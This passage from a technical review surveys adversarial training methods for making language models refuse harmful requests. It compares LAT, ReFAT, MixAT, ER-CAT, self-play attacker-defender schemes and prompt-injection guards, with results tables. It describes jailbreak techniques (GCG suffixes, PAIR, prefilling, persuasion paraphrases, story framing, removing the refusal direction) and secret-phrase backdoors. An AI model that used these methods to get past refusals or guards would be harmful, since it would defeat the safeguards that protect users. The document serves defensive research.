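Xhonneux and colleagues also checked for gradient masking by removing the limit on perturbation size. The attack then drove the target's loss to zero on every model, so the gradients were good enough to guide a large attack. But a large attack can leave the region where gradients mislead, so its success does not show that ten steps find the maximum inside the small ball.

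### Perturbing hidden states

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's hidden states instead of its input. In a transformer, these are vectors, one for each token, that pass from layer to layer, with each layer adding to them. Sheshadri and colleagues let the attacker perturb these vectors at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of Llama 2 7B Chat, with a separate size limit at each layer. The attack changes only the vectors for the request, because the attacker and the model are optimised on different answers. Attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one.

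Their attacker makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. It minimises

$$-\log p(\text{target}) - \log\big(1-p(\text{refusal})\big)$$

while the model minimises −log p(refusal) − log(1 − p(target)), plus a loss on ordinary conversations. This brings the two sides closer to a shared objective than CAT does. In the earlier invented example, an attacker who looked only at the target chose attack A, although attack B was much worse for the defender. The LAT attacker's loss is 1.71 for A and 1.26 for B, so it chooses B.

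The attacker's and defender's objectives still differ. Suppose attack C gives the target a probability of 0.5 and the refusal 0.2, while attack D reduces the model to near-nonsense, giving the target 0.2 and the refusal 0.01. The defender's loss is higher under D (4.8) than under C (2.3), but the attacker prefers C. This difference is probably useful because it steers the attacker away from perturbations that merely break the model.

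In practice, training also worked better when the attacker in training aimed at a specific harmful answer. When that attacker tried only to prevent a refusal, the trained model did about as well under some attacks but much worse under prefilling (where an attacker writes the start of the model's answer) and GCG.

Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with embedding attacks and trained Llama 3 8B with three random seeds:

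| Training | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 63.8% |
| Refusals without an attack | 3.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 63.9% |
| Embedding and latent attacks | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 61.3% |

Most of the gain against GCG came from refusal training alone, which contrasts with the result of the no-attack control for CAPO. It is hard to say why the results differ, because the base models, data and losses all differ too. Only the adversarially trained model improved against PAIR.

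LAT also removed behaviour that a text search was unlikely to find. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it on five models with backdoors, each triggered by a secret phrase. In one model, the trigger was a meaningless string of digits and symbols. With the trigger present, that model's answers scored −12.9 on a model that rates safety. Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, raised the score to −8.7, and adding LAT raised it to 2.7. The attack had no access to the trigger, but perturbing the hidden states was enough to produce similar harmful behaviour to train against.

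The method is difficult to tune. Results depended on the choice of data, layers and budget, and stable training required interleaved batches of ordinary data and special handling of numerical errors. The combination of LAT and R2D2 was unstable. *MixAT* retrained LAT with the public code but could not match the robustness of the released Llama 3 model. At least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests to the released model and 67.5% of requests to the retrained one.

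### Removing one direction

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, do away with the search altogether. Their method, ReFAT, relies on an earlier finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the hidden state. To find it, they average the hidden states at the last token of many harmful requests, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract. If r is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, the attack replaces the hidden state h with

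$$h' = h - r\,(r^\top h) + \bar r$$

where r̄ is the average component along r for harmless requests. If a harmful request has a component of 6 along r and harmless ones average 1, the attack changes 6 to 1 and leaves every other direction alone. The training version drops r̄ to save time, so 6 becomes 0.

There is good evidence that real jailbreaks exploit this direction. Yu and colleagues collected successful prompts from GCG, PAIR and two other attacks. When they reset the component along r to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the jailbreaks stopped working.

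Their evidence that the removal approximates the worst possible perturbation is much weaker. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length, and in the last few layers it ranked near the top. But random directions make poor attacks in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The best of 99 typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with the gradient, so a direction could outrank all of them and still be far weaker than one found by gradient steps.

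During training, ReFAT recomputes r every four updates from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because the direction moves as the weights change. It averages 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per example, compared with 11 of each for CAT and LAT. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, where the last column is for an attacker who removes the direction directly:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Direction removed |
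|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| Refusals without an attack | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

A perturbation computed by a fixed rule thus gives about as much protection against text attacks as a ten-step search. This may be because the search in CAT and LAT mostly finds the refusal direction again. The last column is evidence against this explanation, since models trained by either method remain vulnerable when an attacker removes that direction. But that may be because the removal is a larger change than the methods' perturbation budgets allow.

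Some of ReFAT's remaining failures may come from how its single direction was computed. Yu and colleagues used ordinary English instructions, whereas several successful GCG prompts pushed the model into Italian or heavy slang. They suggest computing the direction from more varied requests.

### Perturbing paraphrases

CAT centres its perturbation ball on the original request, while *MixAT* also centres it on rewritten versions. A language model first rewrites the request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as appealing to authority, and MixAT then perturbs the embeddings of the result as CAT does. Half of the training batches use rewritten requests and half use the originals. A variant, DualAT, trains on both rewritten requests and perturbed originals but never perturbs the rewritten ones.

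| Training | Zephyr-7B, GCG | Zephyr-7B, PAIR | Zephyr-7B, any attack | Llama 3 8B, any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97.5% | 100% | 90% |
| CAT | 12.5% | 55% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| Paraphrases only | 55% | 15% | 77.5% | 70% |
| DualAT | 10% | 15% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 15% | 25% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 15% |

CAT and MixAT search for perturbations in the same way, and GCG broke the two Zephyr models equally often, but PAIR's success rates differed widely. CAT's allowed set of perturbations therefore seems to limit its robustness more than the number of attack steps does. The pattern also holds for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, where at least one attack succeeded on 82.5% of requests after CAT and 7.5% after MixAT. Models trained by either method refused more harmless requests than the undefended versions did.

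A further experiment tested whether attacks need to be updated as the model's weights change. The researchers generated all the adversarial examples once, on the original model, and trained on that fixed set. This roughly doubled the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded. For Zephyr-7B the share was 25%, compared with 12.5% when training kept updating the attacks, and for Llama 3 8B it was 52.5%, compared with 25%. (The paper's main results give 15% instead of 12.5% for Zephyr-7B, a difference of one request.) This is the most direct evidence among these studies that updating the inner attack matters in refusal training, although training on a fixed set is much more extreme than reusing an attack from 20 updates earlier.

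Adding the GCG suffixes, which made up only 10% of the attacked examples, increased training time on one GPU from about 2 hours to 16.

### A theory of embedding attacks

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ask why perturbing embeddings should protect against attacks on the input. They extend the linear-attention model from the work on short suffixes with an embedding matrix W, which transforms each input first. In training, the attacker shifts the N embedded examples by up to ε. In testing, the attacker shifts the last M inputs themselves by up to ρ. The expected error then satisfies

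$$\text{error}\;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest.

For a given W, a larger training budget ε lowers the bound, so protection in the embedding space can carry over to the input. But because of the fourth powers in the bound, small budgets barely lower it. If every singular value is 1, a budget of 0.5 lowers the first term by about 6%, while a budget of 2 divides it by 17. These figures hold W fixed, although training at a different budget would also change W. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of a simplified upper bound on the loss, so it has no bearing on the harm from taking one attack step instead of ten.

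The formula suggests that robust models should have singular values that are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on their spread, β Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)², to CAT and call the result ER-CAT. They trained six models and attacked each on 100 harmful requests. They measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, adjusted for answer length.

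| Model | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | Usefulness, CAT | Usefulness, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT offers a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness. The results for Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and perhaps Vicuna, support this, but Llama-3.1 lost a third of its usefulness and gained one point of robustness to GCG.

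The comparison is also confounded because ER-CAT both adds a penalty and lowers the weight of the adversarial loss from CAT's 0.5 to 0.1. The lower weight alone could preserve usefulness. Varying the penalty coefficient β from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect, which adds to the doubt about whether the penalty matters. A run with the lower weight and β = 0 would isolate the penalty's contribution.

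### Computing the attack on a smaller model

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that even in latent training, eight attack steps take about two-thirds of the computation. They run these steps on a surrogate, a copy of the model with some of its neurons removed, and then apply the perturbation to the full model. They choose which neurons to keep using a rough measure of how much each one affects the loss, which is the neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation.

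Their experiments use classifiers instead of chat models, but they are the clearest test among these studies of what a weakened inner attack does to a language model. He and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B to judge film reviews, removed different shares of its neurons for the attack, and tested the full model with GCG:

| Neurons removed from the surrogate | ASR under GCG |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
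| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 75% | 95% |

Without adversarial training, the attack success rate was 97%. Removing a quarter of the neurons cut the computation per update by about 20% and lost little robustness, but removing half lost nearly all of it. The choice of neurons mattered just as much, since removing a random quarter resulted in an attack success rate of 95%, although accuracy on clean reviews stayed high.

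Like collapsed image classifiers, the model does well on clean inputs but has no real robustness, because it trained on perturbations that did it little harm. The attack here was presumably weak because the surrogate was a poor copy, whereas in catastrophic overfitting, training itself makes a previously effective attack ineffective. He and colleagues compared separate finished models, so their results do not show a sudden drop within one run.

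### Has catastrophic overfitting appeared in refusal training?

Xhonneux and colleagues, Sheshadri and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, Fu and Wang, and *MixAT* report no sudden loss of robustness during training, though they do report other kinds of instability, such as numerical errors and models that refuse everything. These studies do not show catastrophic overfitting in refusal training, but they mainly compare finished models, and those comparisons would miss a collapse from which the model recovered. All but the one-step run also used attacks that are less likely to cause collapse.

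A direct experiment would train the same model with one-step and ten-step embedding attacks for several thousand updates, at one, two and four times the usual budget. It would include LoRA and full fine-tuning, with and without the reference model. Every 50 updates, the researchers would attack held-out harmful requests with the training attack and with a 50-step attack that restarts from several random points in the same ball. If the target's probability stayed low under the training attack but jumped under the longer one, the model would have collapsed. The researchers would also log the cosine similarity between the gradients at the start and end of the one-step attack. In image classifiers, this similarity fell shortly before or during the collapse.

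GCG tests on the saved models would then show whether a collapse inside the ball also makes the model vulnerable to text attacks. Ten seeds per setting is a reasonable minimum, since even ten runs without a collapse would be compatible with a true collapse rate of 26%. The computation is feasible. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds per ten-step update on one A100, so 3,000 updates would take under three hours, or about a day on two A100s at the slower rate in *MixAT*.

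## Experiments on language models: attacker and defender models trained together

The last shortcut is a trained attacker model, which saves computation as embedding attacks do but, unlike them, produces text. GCG begins a new search for every request, whereas an attacker model keeps what it has learned in its weights, so it can reuse a disguise that worked on one request for the next request and the next update.

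A single attacker model supplies the solution to the inner problem for every request, so if it settles on one trick, it weakens training on all of them. This is more serious than a stale suffix, which weakens training on only one request.

Most of these methods use reinforcement learning. The model writes several outputs, a judge scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely.

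### Rounds and simultaneous updates

In *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the attacker and defender take turns in long rounds. The attacker writes a batch of prompts and the defender answers them. Fine-tuning then trains the defender on its safe answers and the attacker on its successful prompts. Later methods shortened the turns. In *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (2025), each side takes eight optimisation steps per round. *CHASE* (2026) and *MAGIC* (2026) also alternate attacker and defender updates. Other methods update both sides at every step.

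The length of a turn involves the same trade-off as the number of attack steps on images. A long attacker turn brings the attack closer to the worst case for the current defender. If the defender's turn is long, it ends up training on attacks made for an earlier version of itself.

There is little experimental evidence on which turn length is best. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) compared switching sides every ten steps with switching every step, using three random seeds for each. The attack success rate on HarmBench was 4.9% with ten-step turns and 6.0% with one-step turns. On WildJailbreak, a large collection of jailbreak prompts, the rates were 21.8% and 22.9%, respectively. Both differences are smaller than the usual variation between seeds.

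*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compares AdvGame, which trains the attacker and defender simultaneously, with Lifelong Safety Alignment (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), which alternates long turns and retrains the defender from scratch each time. The alternating method had a lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak (0.1%, versus 6.4% for AdvGame), but its model answered only 11.2% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 69.9% for AdvGame. The two methods also use different base models and training objectives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of alternating.

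### A zero-sum game inside one model

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, have one model play both sides. Their method, Self-RedTeam, gives the model a harmful or harmless request and asks it to write a trickier version with the same intent. The same model then answers that version as the defender. The idealised game is

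$$\min_{A}\ \max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D(x)}\, r(x,y)\Big]$$

where A is the attacker's distribution over prompts x, D(x) is the defender's distribution over answers y to that prompt, and r is the judge's score. An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. As written, the attacker commits first and the defender responds, the reverse of the usual order in adversarial training, but at a Nash equilibrium the order makes no difference.

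Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. If it gave an unsafe answer to some prompt, an attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the score at −1, so the equilibrium score could be no higher than −1. But a defender that refused everything would score at least 0, so the defender could gain by switching, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium. The argument depends on the assumption that a refusal always counts as safe but unhelpful and scores zero.

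The proof also treats the defender's answer to a prompt as fixed. If the defender samples its answers, the proof bounds only its average score on each prompt. A defender that gave a good answer scored at 0.5 80% of the time and an unsafe answer the other 20% would average 0.2. An equilibrium could include this behaviour on a prompt that the attacker does not normally send, as long as the defender averages no more than 0.2 on the attacker's usual prompts.

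The reward used in training is more complicated. The defender gains or loses one amount for harmlessness and another for refusing when it should, and the attacker receives the opposite. If both amounts are 1, the rewards are as follows:

| Prompt, according to the judge | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, without refusing | 0 | 0 |
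| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless and helpful | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows violate an assumption of the proof, that a harmful answer scores worse than a refusal. Making the harmlessness reward larger than the refusal reward would fix this. The additional rewards for correct formatting and for keeping the original intent are outside the zero-sum game. Liu and colleagues treat them as approximate constraints on what each side may do.

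Even with the right rewards, the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not prove that training reaches one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The expected score is linear in each side's probabilities, but training adjusts network weights instead of adjusting those probabilities directly. The earlier tanh example showed that a simple zero-sum game can cycle forever under this kind of training.

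The equilibrium condition assumes that each side can change alone, but in Self-RedTeam the attacker and defender share weights, so an update to the attacker also changes the defender. In under 10% of the checkpoints for Llama 3.1, the model's safety training carried over to the attacker role, and the attacker began refusing to write attacks.

### Freezing one side

To test whether both sides need to learn, Liu and colleagues trained each one alone. When the defender stayed fixed, the attacker kept winning but became repetitive. They sorted about 250 attacks from the end of training into 35 known tactics, and 86.3% used the same tactic, which embeds the request in a detailed story. With self-play, the most common tactic made up 29.8% of attacks, although the top three still made up 82%.

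Training against a fixed defender does not push the attacker to change an attack that works. The inner maximisation it performs for the defender is therefore very narrow, even if its success rate is high.

When only the defender learned, it soon reached near-perfect harmlessness on its training prompts but generalised worse. The table gives the ASR on jailbreak prompts for five models, all of which also trained on ordinary conversations. The last model is a version of Llama whose refusals had been removed beforehand.

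| Model | WildJailbreak, defender alone | WildJailbreak, self-play | HarmBench, defender alone | HarmBench, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 13.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 43.2% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 22.1% |

Self-play helped every model on WildJailbreak but made little difference for most of them on HarmBench. This may be partly because the requests that the attacker rewrote in training also came from WildJailbreak.

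The control is also weaker than Liu and colleagues' description suggests. They call it training on static attacks, but their reinforcement-learning prompts were plain requests from WildJailbreak, and only the attacker turned some of these into jailbreaks. The defender trained alone therefore seems to have seen no jailbreaks. Its worse results show that including jailbreaks in training helps, but they don't show that the attacker has to keep learning.

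*CoDeL* (2026) has a similar pair of controls for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or email. Against a fixed set of attacks, the ASR fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually reached zero. When the attacker also learned, the ASR took ten rounds to fall from 29.4% to 3.2%. With the defender frozen, the attacker raised the ASR from 27.3% to 66.2%, so the attacker was learning. The faster fall against fixed attacks is consistent with the defender learning to block a limited set, and it is not evidence of how well the defender handles attacks outside that set.

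### Separate rewards for the two sides

AdvGame trains separate attacker and defender models, and neither model's reward is the negative of the other's. For each request, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender answers each prompt twice. A judge compares the answers in pairs, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred outputs more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

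On a harmful request, the defender tries to give a good deflection, which is a readable answer that stays near the subject without giving the dangerous details, while the attacker tries to make it comply. On a harmless request, the defender tries to comply and the attacker tries to provoke a deflection. A prompt that changes the meaning of the original request automatically loses to one that preserves it.

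Paulus and colleagues argue that negating the defender's reward would make the attacker's task too easy. They instruct the judge to score unreadable answers 0–2 out of 10, the same as answers that fully comply with a harmful request. An attacker rewarded for low scores could therefore do as well by making the defender produce gibberish as by getting it to give bomb-making instructions. Under the swapped rewards, gibberish earns the attacker nothing because it does not comply with the harmful request.

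The argument depends on how the judge scores quality, so it is weaker against Self-RedTeam, whose judge scores only harm and refusal. In the reward table above, the attacker earns 2 when the defender gives a harmful answer to a harmful request, but 0 when the defender replies with gibberish, which is harmless but not a refusal. The argument may apply to *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains agents that use tools. The defender's reward combines safety and usefulness, and the attacker receives the negative of that reward's average, so the attacker can gain just by making the agent useless. Paulus and colleagues report no ablation with a zero-sum version of AdvGame, so the size of the problem is unclear.

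They also prove that their game has a unique Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes tabular policies, meaning that each side has a table in which it can freely adjust the probability of each output to each input. Each side's objective includes a penalty for moving away from its original model, which makes the objective strongly concave, as the term −(μ/2)y² did in the xy example. The defender's best answer to each prompt then does not depend on how often the attacker sends it, so one can solve the defender's problem first and the attacker's second.

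In a neural network, unlike in such a table, an update that changes one answer changes many others. The proof also lets the defender's policy depend on the original request and on whether it was harmful, whereas the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. A prompt asking for anonymised medical records, for example, might come from a harmful or a harmless request. The best answer then depends on how often each occurs, which the attacker can influence, so the two problems can no longer be separated. Like the theorem of Liu and colleagues, this one does not show that training reaches the equilibrium.

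### Why averaging mattered more than a learning attacker

Paulus and colleagues removed parts of AdvGame one at a time while training Qwen2.5-7B. One important part is an exponential moving average (EMA) of each model's weights. The averaged models, rather than the current ones, write the prompts and answers used in training.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% |
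| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker fixed | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| Current weights write the training text (no EMA) | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| GRPO instead of DPO | 14.9% | 22.3% |
| GRPO, with EMA weights writing the text | 33.6% | 55.6% |

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), used in the last two rows, is a reinforcement-learning method that scores each output relative to others for the same request.

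Freezing the attacker hardly changed the ASR on HarmBench and raised it by 8 points on WildJailbreak. The frozen attacker had learned only to use the right output format, but it still wrote new jailbreaks throughout training. Most of the benefit may therefore come from varied attacks, with a smaller gain from adapting them to the defender. That smaller gain is uncertain because Paulus and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between seeds. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation between seeds on WildJailbreak was 5 to 17 points.

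Removing the exponential moving average (EMA) did far more damage, but this is weak evidence that the EMA had been suppressing a cycle between the two models. With a decay rate of 0.95, the average covers only about the last 20 updates. (The printed formula reverses the weights, which would make the average almost identical to the current model.) It can smooth out rapid swings, but it would follow a cycle lasting hundreds of updates almost exactly.

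The GRPO results also count against this reading. If averaging helped by stabilizing the game, it should have helped GRPO too, but averaging more than doubled GRPO's ASR. The learning algorithms are a likelier explanation, since DPO can learn from text written by a slightly different model, while GRPO works best on text from the current model.

AdvGame also returns the averaged weights as its final models, so the ablation may reflect both how averaging changes the training text and how it changes the final models. Returning averaged weights helped by itself in Pan and Yao's image benchmark.

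Removing the EMA while keeping the attacker frozen would be a useful test. A frozen attacker cannot adapt to the defender, so if the ASR still rose sharply, the instability would have to come from the defender's own training.

AdvGame also protects well against other attacks written in natural language. PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. GCG still succeeded on 25.3% of requests, slightly more than against the Self-RedTeam model (23.4%), because AdvGame's attacker does not write unreadable suffixes like GCG's. AdvGame takes up to 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, compared with two to four hours on four H200s for Self-RedTeam.

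### Keeping the attacker competitive

The GRPO version of AdvGame was unstable, but Bullwinkel and colleagues made GRPO work by ensuring that neither side won too easily. GRPO learns from score differences within a group. If the defender resists every attack in the group, the attacks all receive the same score, and the attacker gets no signal about which came closest to succeeding. This tends to happen when both models start untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones.

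They therefore trained the attacker alone at first, against GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, and brought in the defender only once the attacker was strong. A second measure concerns how they combine rewards. The attacker receives one reward for success and another for writing a coherent prompt that keeps to the objective. In this invented group of four attacks, only the last had any success:

| Attack | Success | Prompt quality | Simple sum | Sum after separate normalisation |
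|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.58 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.73 |

Adding the raw rewards would make training favour the two well-written failures. The method subtracts each reward's group average and divides by its group standard deviation before adding them, so the successful attack gets the highest total.

Part of each batch consists of harmless requests, for which the defender is rewarded for answering helpfully, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. The defender also gets no reward if it switches out of the Latin alphabet when answering an English request, because switching would otherwise be an easy way to confuse the judge.

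Starting with an untrained attacker raised the average ASR on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%, and adding the rewards without normalising them raised it to 30.4%. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider training the attacker beforehand and normalising the rewards especially important. But each difference is only about as large as its standard error, because some seeds did much worse than others. The full method varied least between seeds on WildJailbreak, which suggests that these two steps may mainly prevent bad runs.

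Their best defender and AdvGame's both had an ASR of 4.7% on HarmBench, but the two papers' scores are not directly comparable. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 18.8% in their evaluation and 31.6% in AdvGame's, so AdvGame made the larger improvement.

In one run, the two sides' rewards fluctuated for about 500 steps and then settled. By then the attacker had narrowed to a few ways of framing its requests, and two techniques meant to keep its outputs varied did not solve this. The best defender still failed on 24% of "Do Anything Now" prompts, a family of older jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. Rewards can settle, then, while attacks the attacker does not use still work. The attacker's narrowing also qualifies the finding of Liu and colleagues, since a defender that keeps learning is evidently not enough to keep the attacker diverse.

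### An attacker that does not train

For web agents, the attacker can improve without changing its weights. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a small guard model that reads each web page as text and as a screenshot and flags prompt injections before the agent acts on them. After ordinary training on about 177,000 examples, and on examples that target the guard itself, the guard goes through three cycles against an adaptive attacker.

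The attacker is Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, and it keeps a memory of what has worked and failed. It gets up to five attempts to hide an instruction in a page, and it can see the guard's reasoning after each failure. A validator discards attacks that are implausible or no longer malicious. Once ten attacks have succeeded on a website, the attacker moves to another. At the end of the cycle, GRPO trains the guard on the successful attacks. The guard gets a reward of 1 for recognising and correctly locating an attack, and 0.5 for recognising it but getting the location wrong.

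Before these cycles, the adaptive attacker, given ten attempts per page, beat the smaller guard (0.8 billion parameters) on 28.75% of test pages. Afterwards it succeeded on 5.6%. Cao and colleagues ran a new attack search against the guard from each cycle, on websites it had not trained on, and robustness improved from cycle to cycle. A new search is a fairer test than replaying the attacks used in training because it can find old weaknesses that have reopened. However, three cycles are too few to show whether old weaknesses return slowly, and the test used the same attacker model as training. In a separate test with GPT-5.1 as the attacker and ordinary text tasks instead of web pages, the average attack success rate was about 3%.

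### How to recognise a cycle

In the cycling examples from the theory, the defender repairs one weakness and reopens another. Training curves don't reliably reveal this because they show only how each defender performs against the current attacker. A better test is to save both models at several points during training and test every saved attacker against every saved defender. In the invented results below, each attacker A trained against the defender D with the same number, and the next defender then trained against that attacker.

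| Attacker | Progress: D1 | Progress: D2 | Progress: D3 | Cycle: D1 | Cycle: D2 | Cycle: D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 40% | 10% | 5% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| A2 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| A3 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

In both cases each attacker beats its own defender 40% of the time and the next defender 10% of the time, so the training curves would be identical. Testing the first attacker against the third defender distinguishes the two cases, because the old attack remains weak if training is making progress but works again if training is cycling.

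*FORK* (2026) includes a full table of this kind for a guardrail and an attacker that take turns updating. Averaged over all attackers, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 51.0% for the original guardrail, D0, to 36.5% for D2 and 32.7% for D4 (even numbers are guardrails, odd numbers are attackers). The early updates therefore improved the guardrail against the attackers as a whole.

The next update is less clear. Attacker A3 succeeded 31.2% of the time against D4, the guardrail that followed it. A3 was the strongest attacker against D6, and A7 succeeded 39.1% of the time against D6, so A3 must have succeeded at least that often. A3 therefore did better against D6 than against the earlier D4, which is what a cycle would produce.

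One reversal does not establish a cycle, and this one is small. The published percentages are consistent with 64 test cases, which would make the rise about five cases. D6 also did slightly worse than D4 against A5, the attacker D6 had just faced (37.5% for D6, 35.9% for D4), so the update may have failed rather than strengthened one defence while weakening another. The tests also reused the training examples.

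The other comparisons between checkpoints show no cycle, though most of them cover only some pairings of attacker and defender checkpoints. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026), which studies attacks on search agents, the third-round attacker did more damage than the first-round attacker against the defenders from all three rounds. The attacker had therefore improved, but a defender could still have reopened an old weakness. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its later attackers improved against earlier defenders. During its training, the attacker's success dipped whenever the defender patched a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. *GPT-Red* interprets this as healthy learning, but the same pattern would appear if the attacker were returning to an old strategy that had started working again.

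*CoER* (2026) tests the defender's side more directly. Against six frozen attackers, the final defender's attack success rate stayed between 0.18% and 0.47%, so almost none of their attacks still worked. The rate was 15.1–31.3% for a defender that continued reinforcement learning without a stage of supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that the fine-tuning stage mattered, but testing only the final defender cannot show whether weaknesses appeared and disappeared during training.

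*DACE* (2026) proposes a formal measure of what it calls adversarial forgetting. It collects the attacks that succeeded at step t₀ and replays them on the defender at a later step t:

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

Forgetting has occurred if F exceeds a chosen tolerance. This definition misses the most obvious kind of cycle. Suppose an attack works 80% of the time at first, 10% after the defender learns to resist it, and 70% later. Comparing the last rate with the first gives F = −0.1, which counts as no forgetting, although the defender has lost most of what it learned. Comparing each defender with the best earlier one would reveal the loss.

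None of these studies demonstrates sustained cycling in the safety training of language models, but few have run the test that would find it, which is to try every saved attacker against every saved defender. Liu and colleagues, Paulus and colleagues, and Bullwinkel and colleagues rely mainly on training curves and tests of saved models on standard benchmarks. The full test would add modestly to the computation. For AdvGame, ten saved attackers could each write one prompt for each of 320 requests, and ten saved defenders could each answer all 3,200 prompts. That comes to 35,200 generations, less than a fifth of the number needed for 1,000 training steps.

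### Training against a population

One way to prevent cycles is to train against many past opponents instead of only the latest. In fictitious play, a method from the early 1950s, each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done. In zero-sum games with finitely many choices, these averages converge to an equilibrium even if the players' current choices keep changing. The method averages the players' behaviour, which is different from averaging a network's weights. A defender would have to learn one policy that works against the whole mixture of past attackers.

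The methods that keep past opponents approximate this idea. *FORK* retains its earlier attackers because they have different strengths. Attacker A5 was the strongest against guardrails D0, D2 and D4, but A3 did best against D6 and A7 against D8, so training only against the newest attacker would miss some of the guardrails' weaknesses. *DACE* replays old attacks to the defender. It also rewards the attacker for using varied strategies, because a pool of near-identical attackers would add little.

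*GPT-Red* uses a population of defenders to make the attacker more versatile. In one demonstration, the attacker trained against nine frozen defenders with different strengths. A single attack was no longer enough to beat them all, so the attacker learned to probe each defender for its weakness.

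## Tests after training: telling a weak inner attack from other failures

A developer has to choose or approximate four parts of the min-max objective: the search for the worst attack, the set of allowed attacks, the prompts to attack, and the loss. A mistake in any of them can make the model fail, but the remedies differ. For example, more attack steps can fix a weak search, but not a model that refuses everything. To tell the failures apart, the developer can change one part at a time.

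### One model through four tests

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse 200 harmful requests, using a short search for suffixes of fixed length. When training ends, that search succeeds on only 4% of the requests. The developer then runs further tests, with these invented results:

| What changes | Test | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Training requests, training attack | 4% |
| Search | Ten times as many steps | 11% |
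| Search | Ten times as many steps, from ten starting points | 18% |
| Search | A hundred times as many steps, from ten starting points | 19% |
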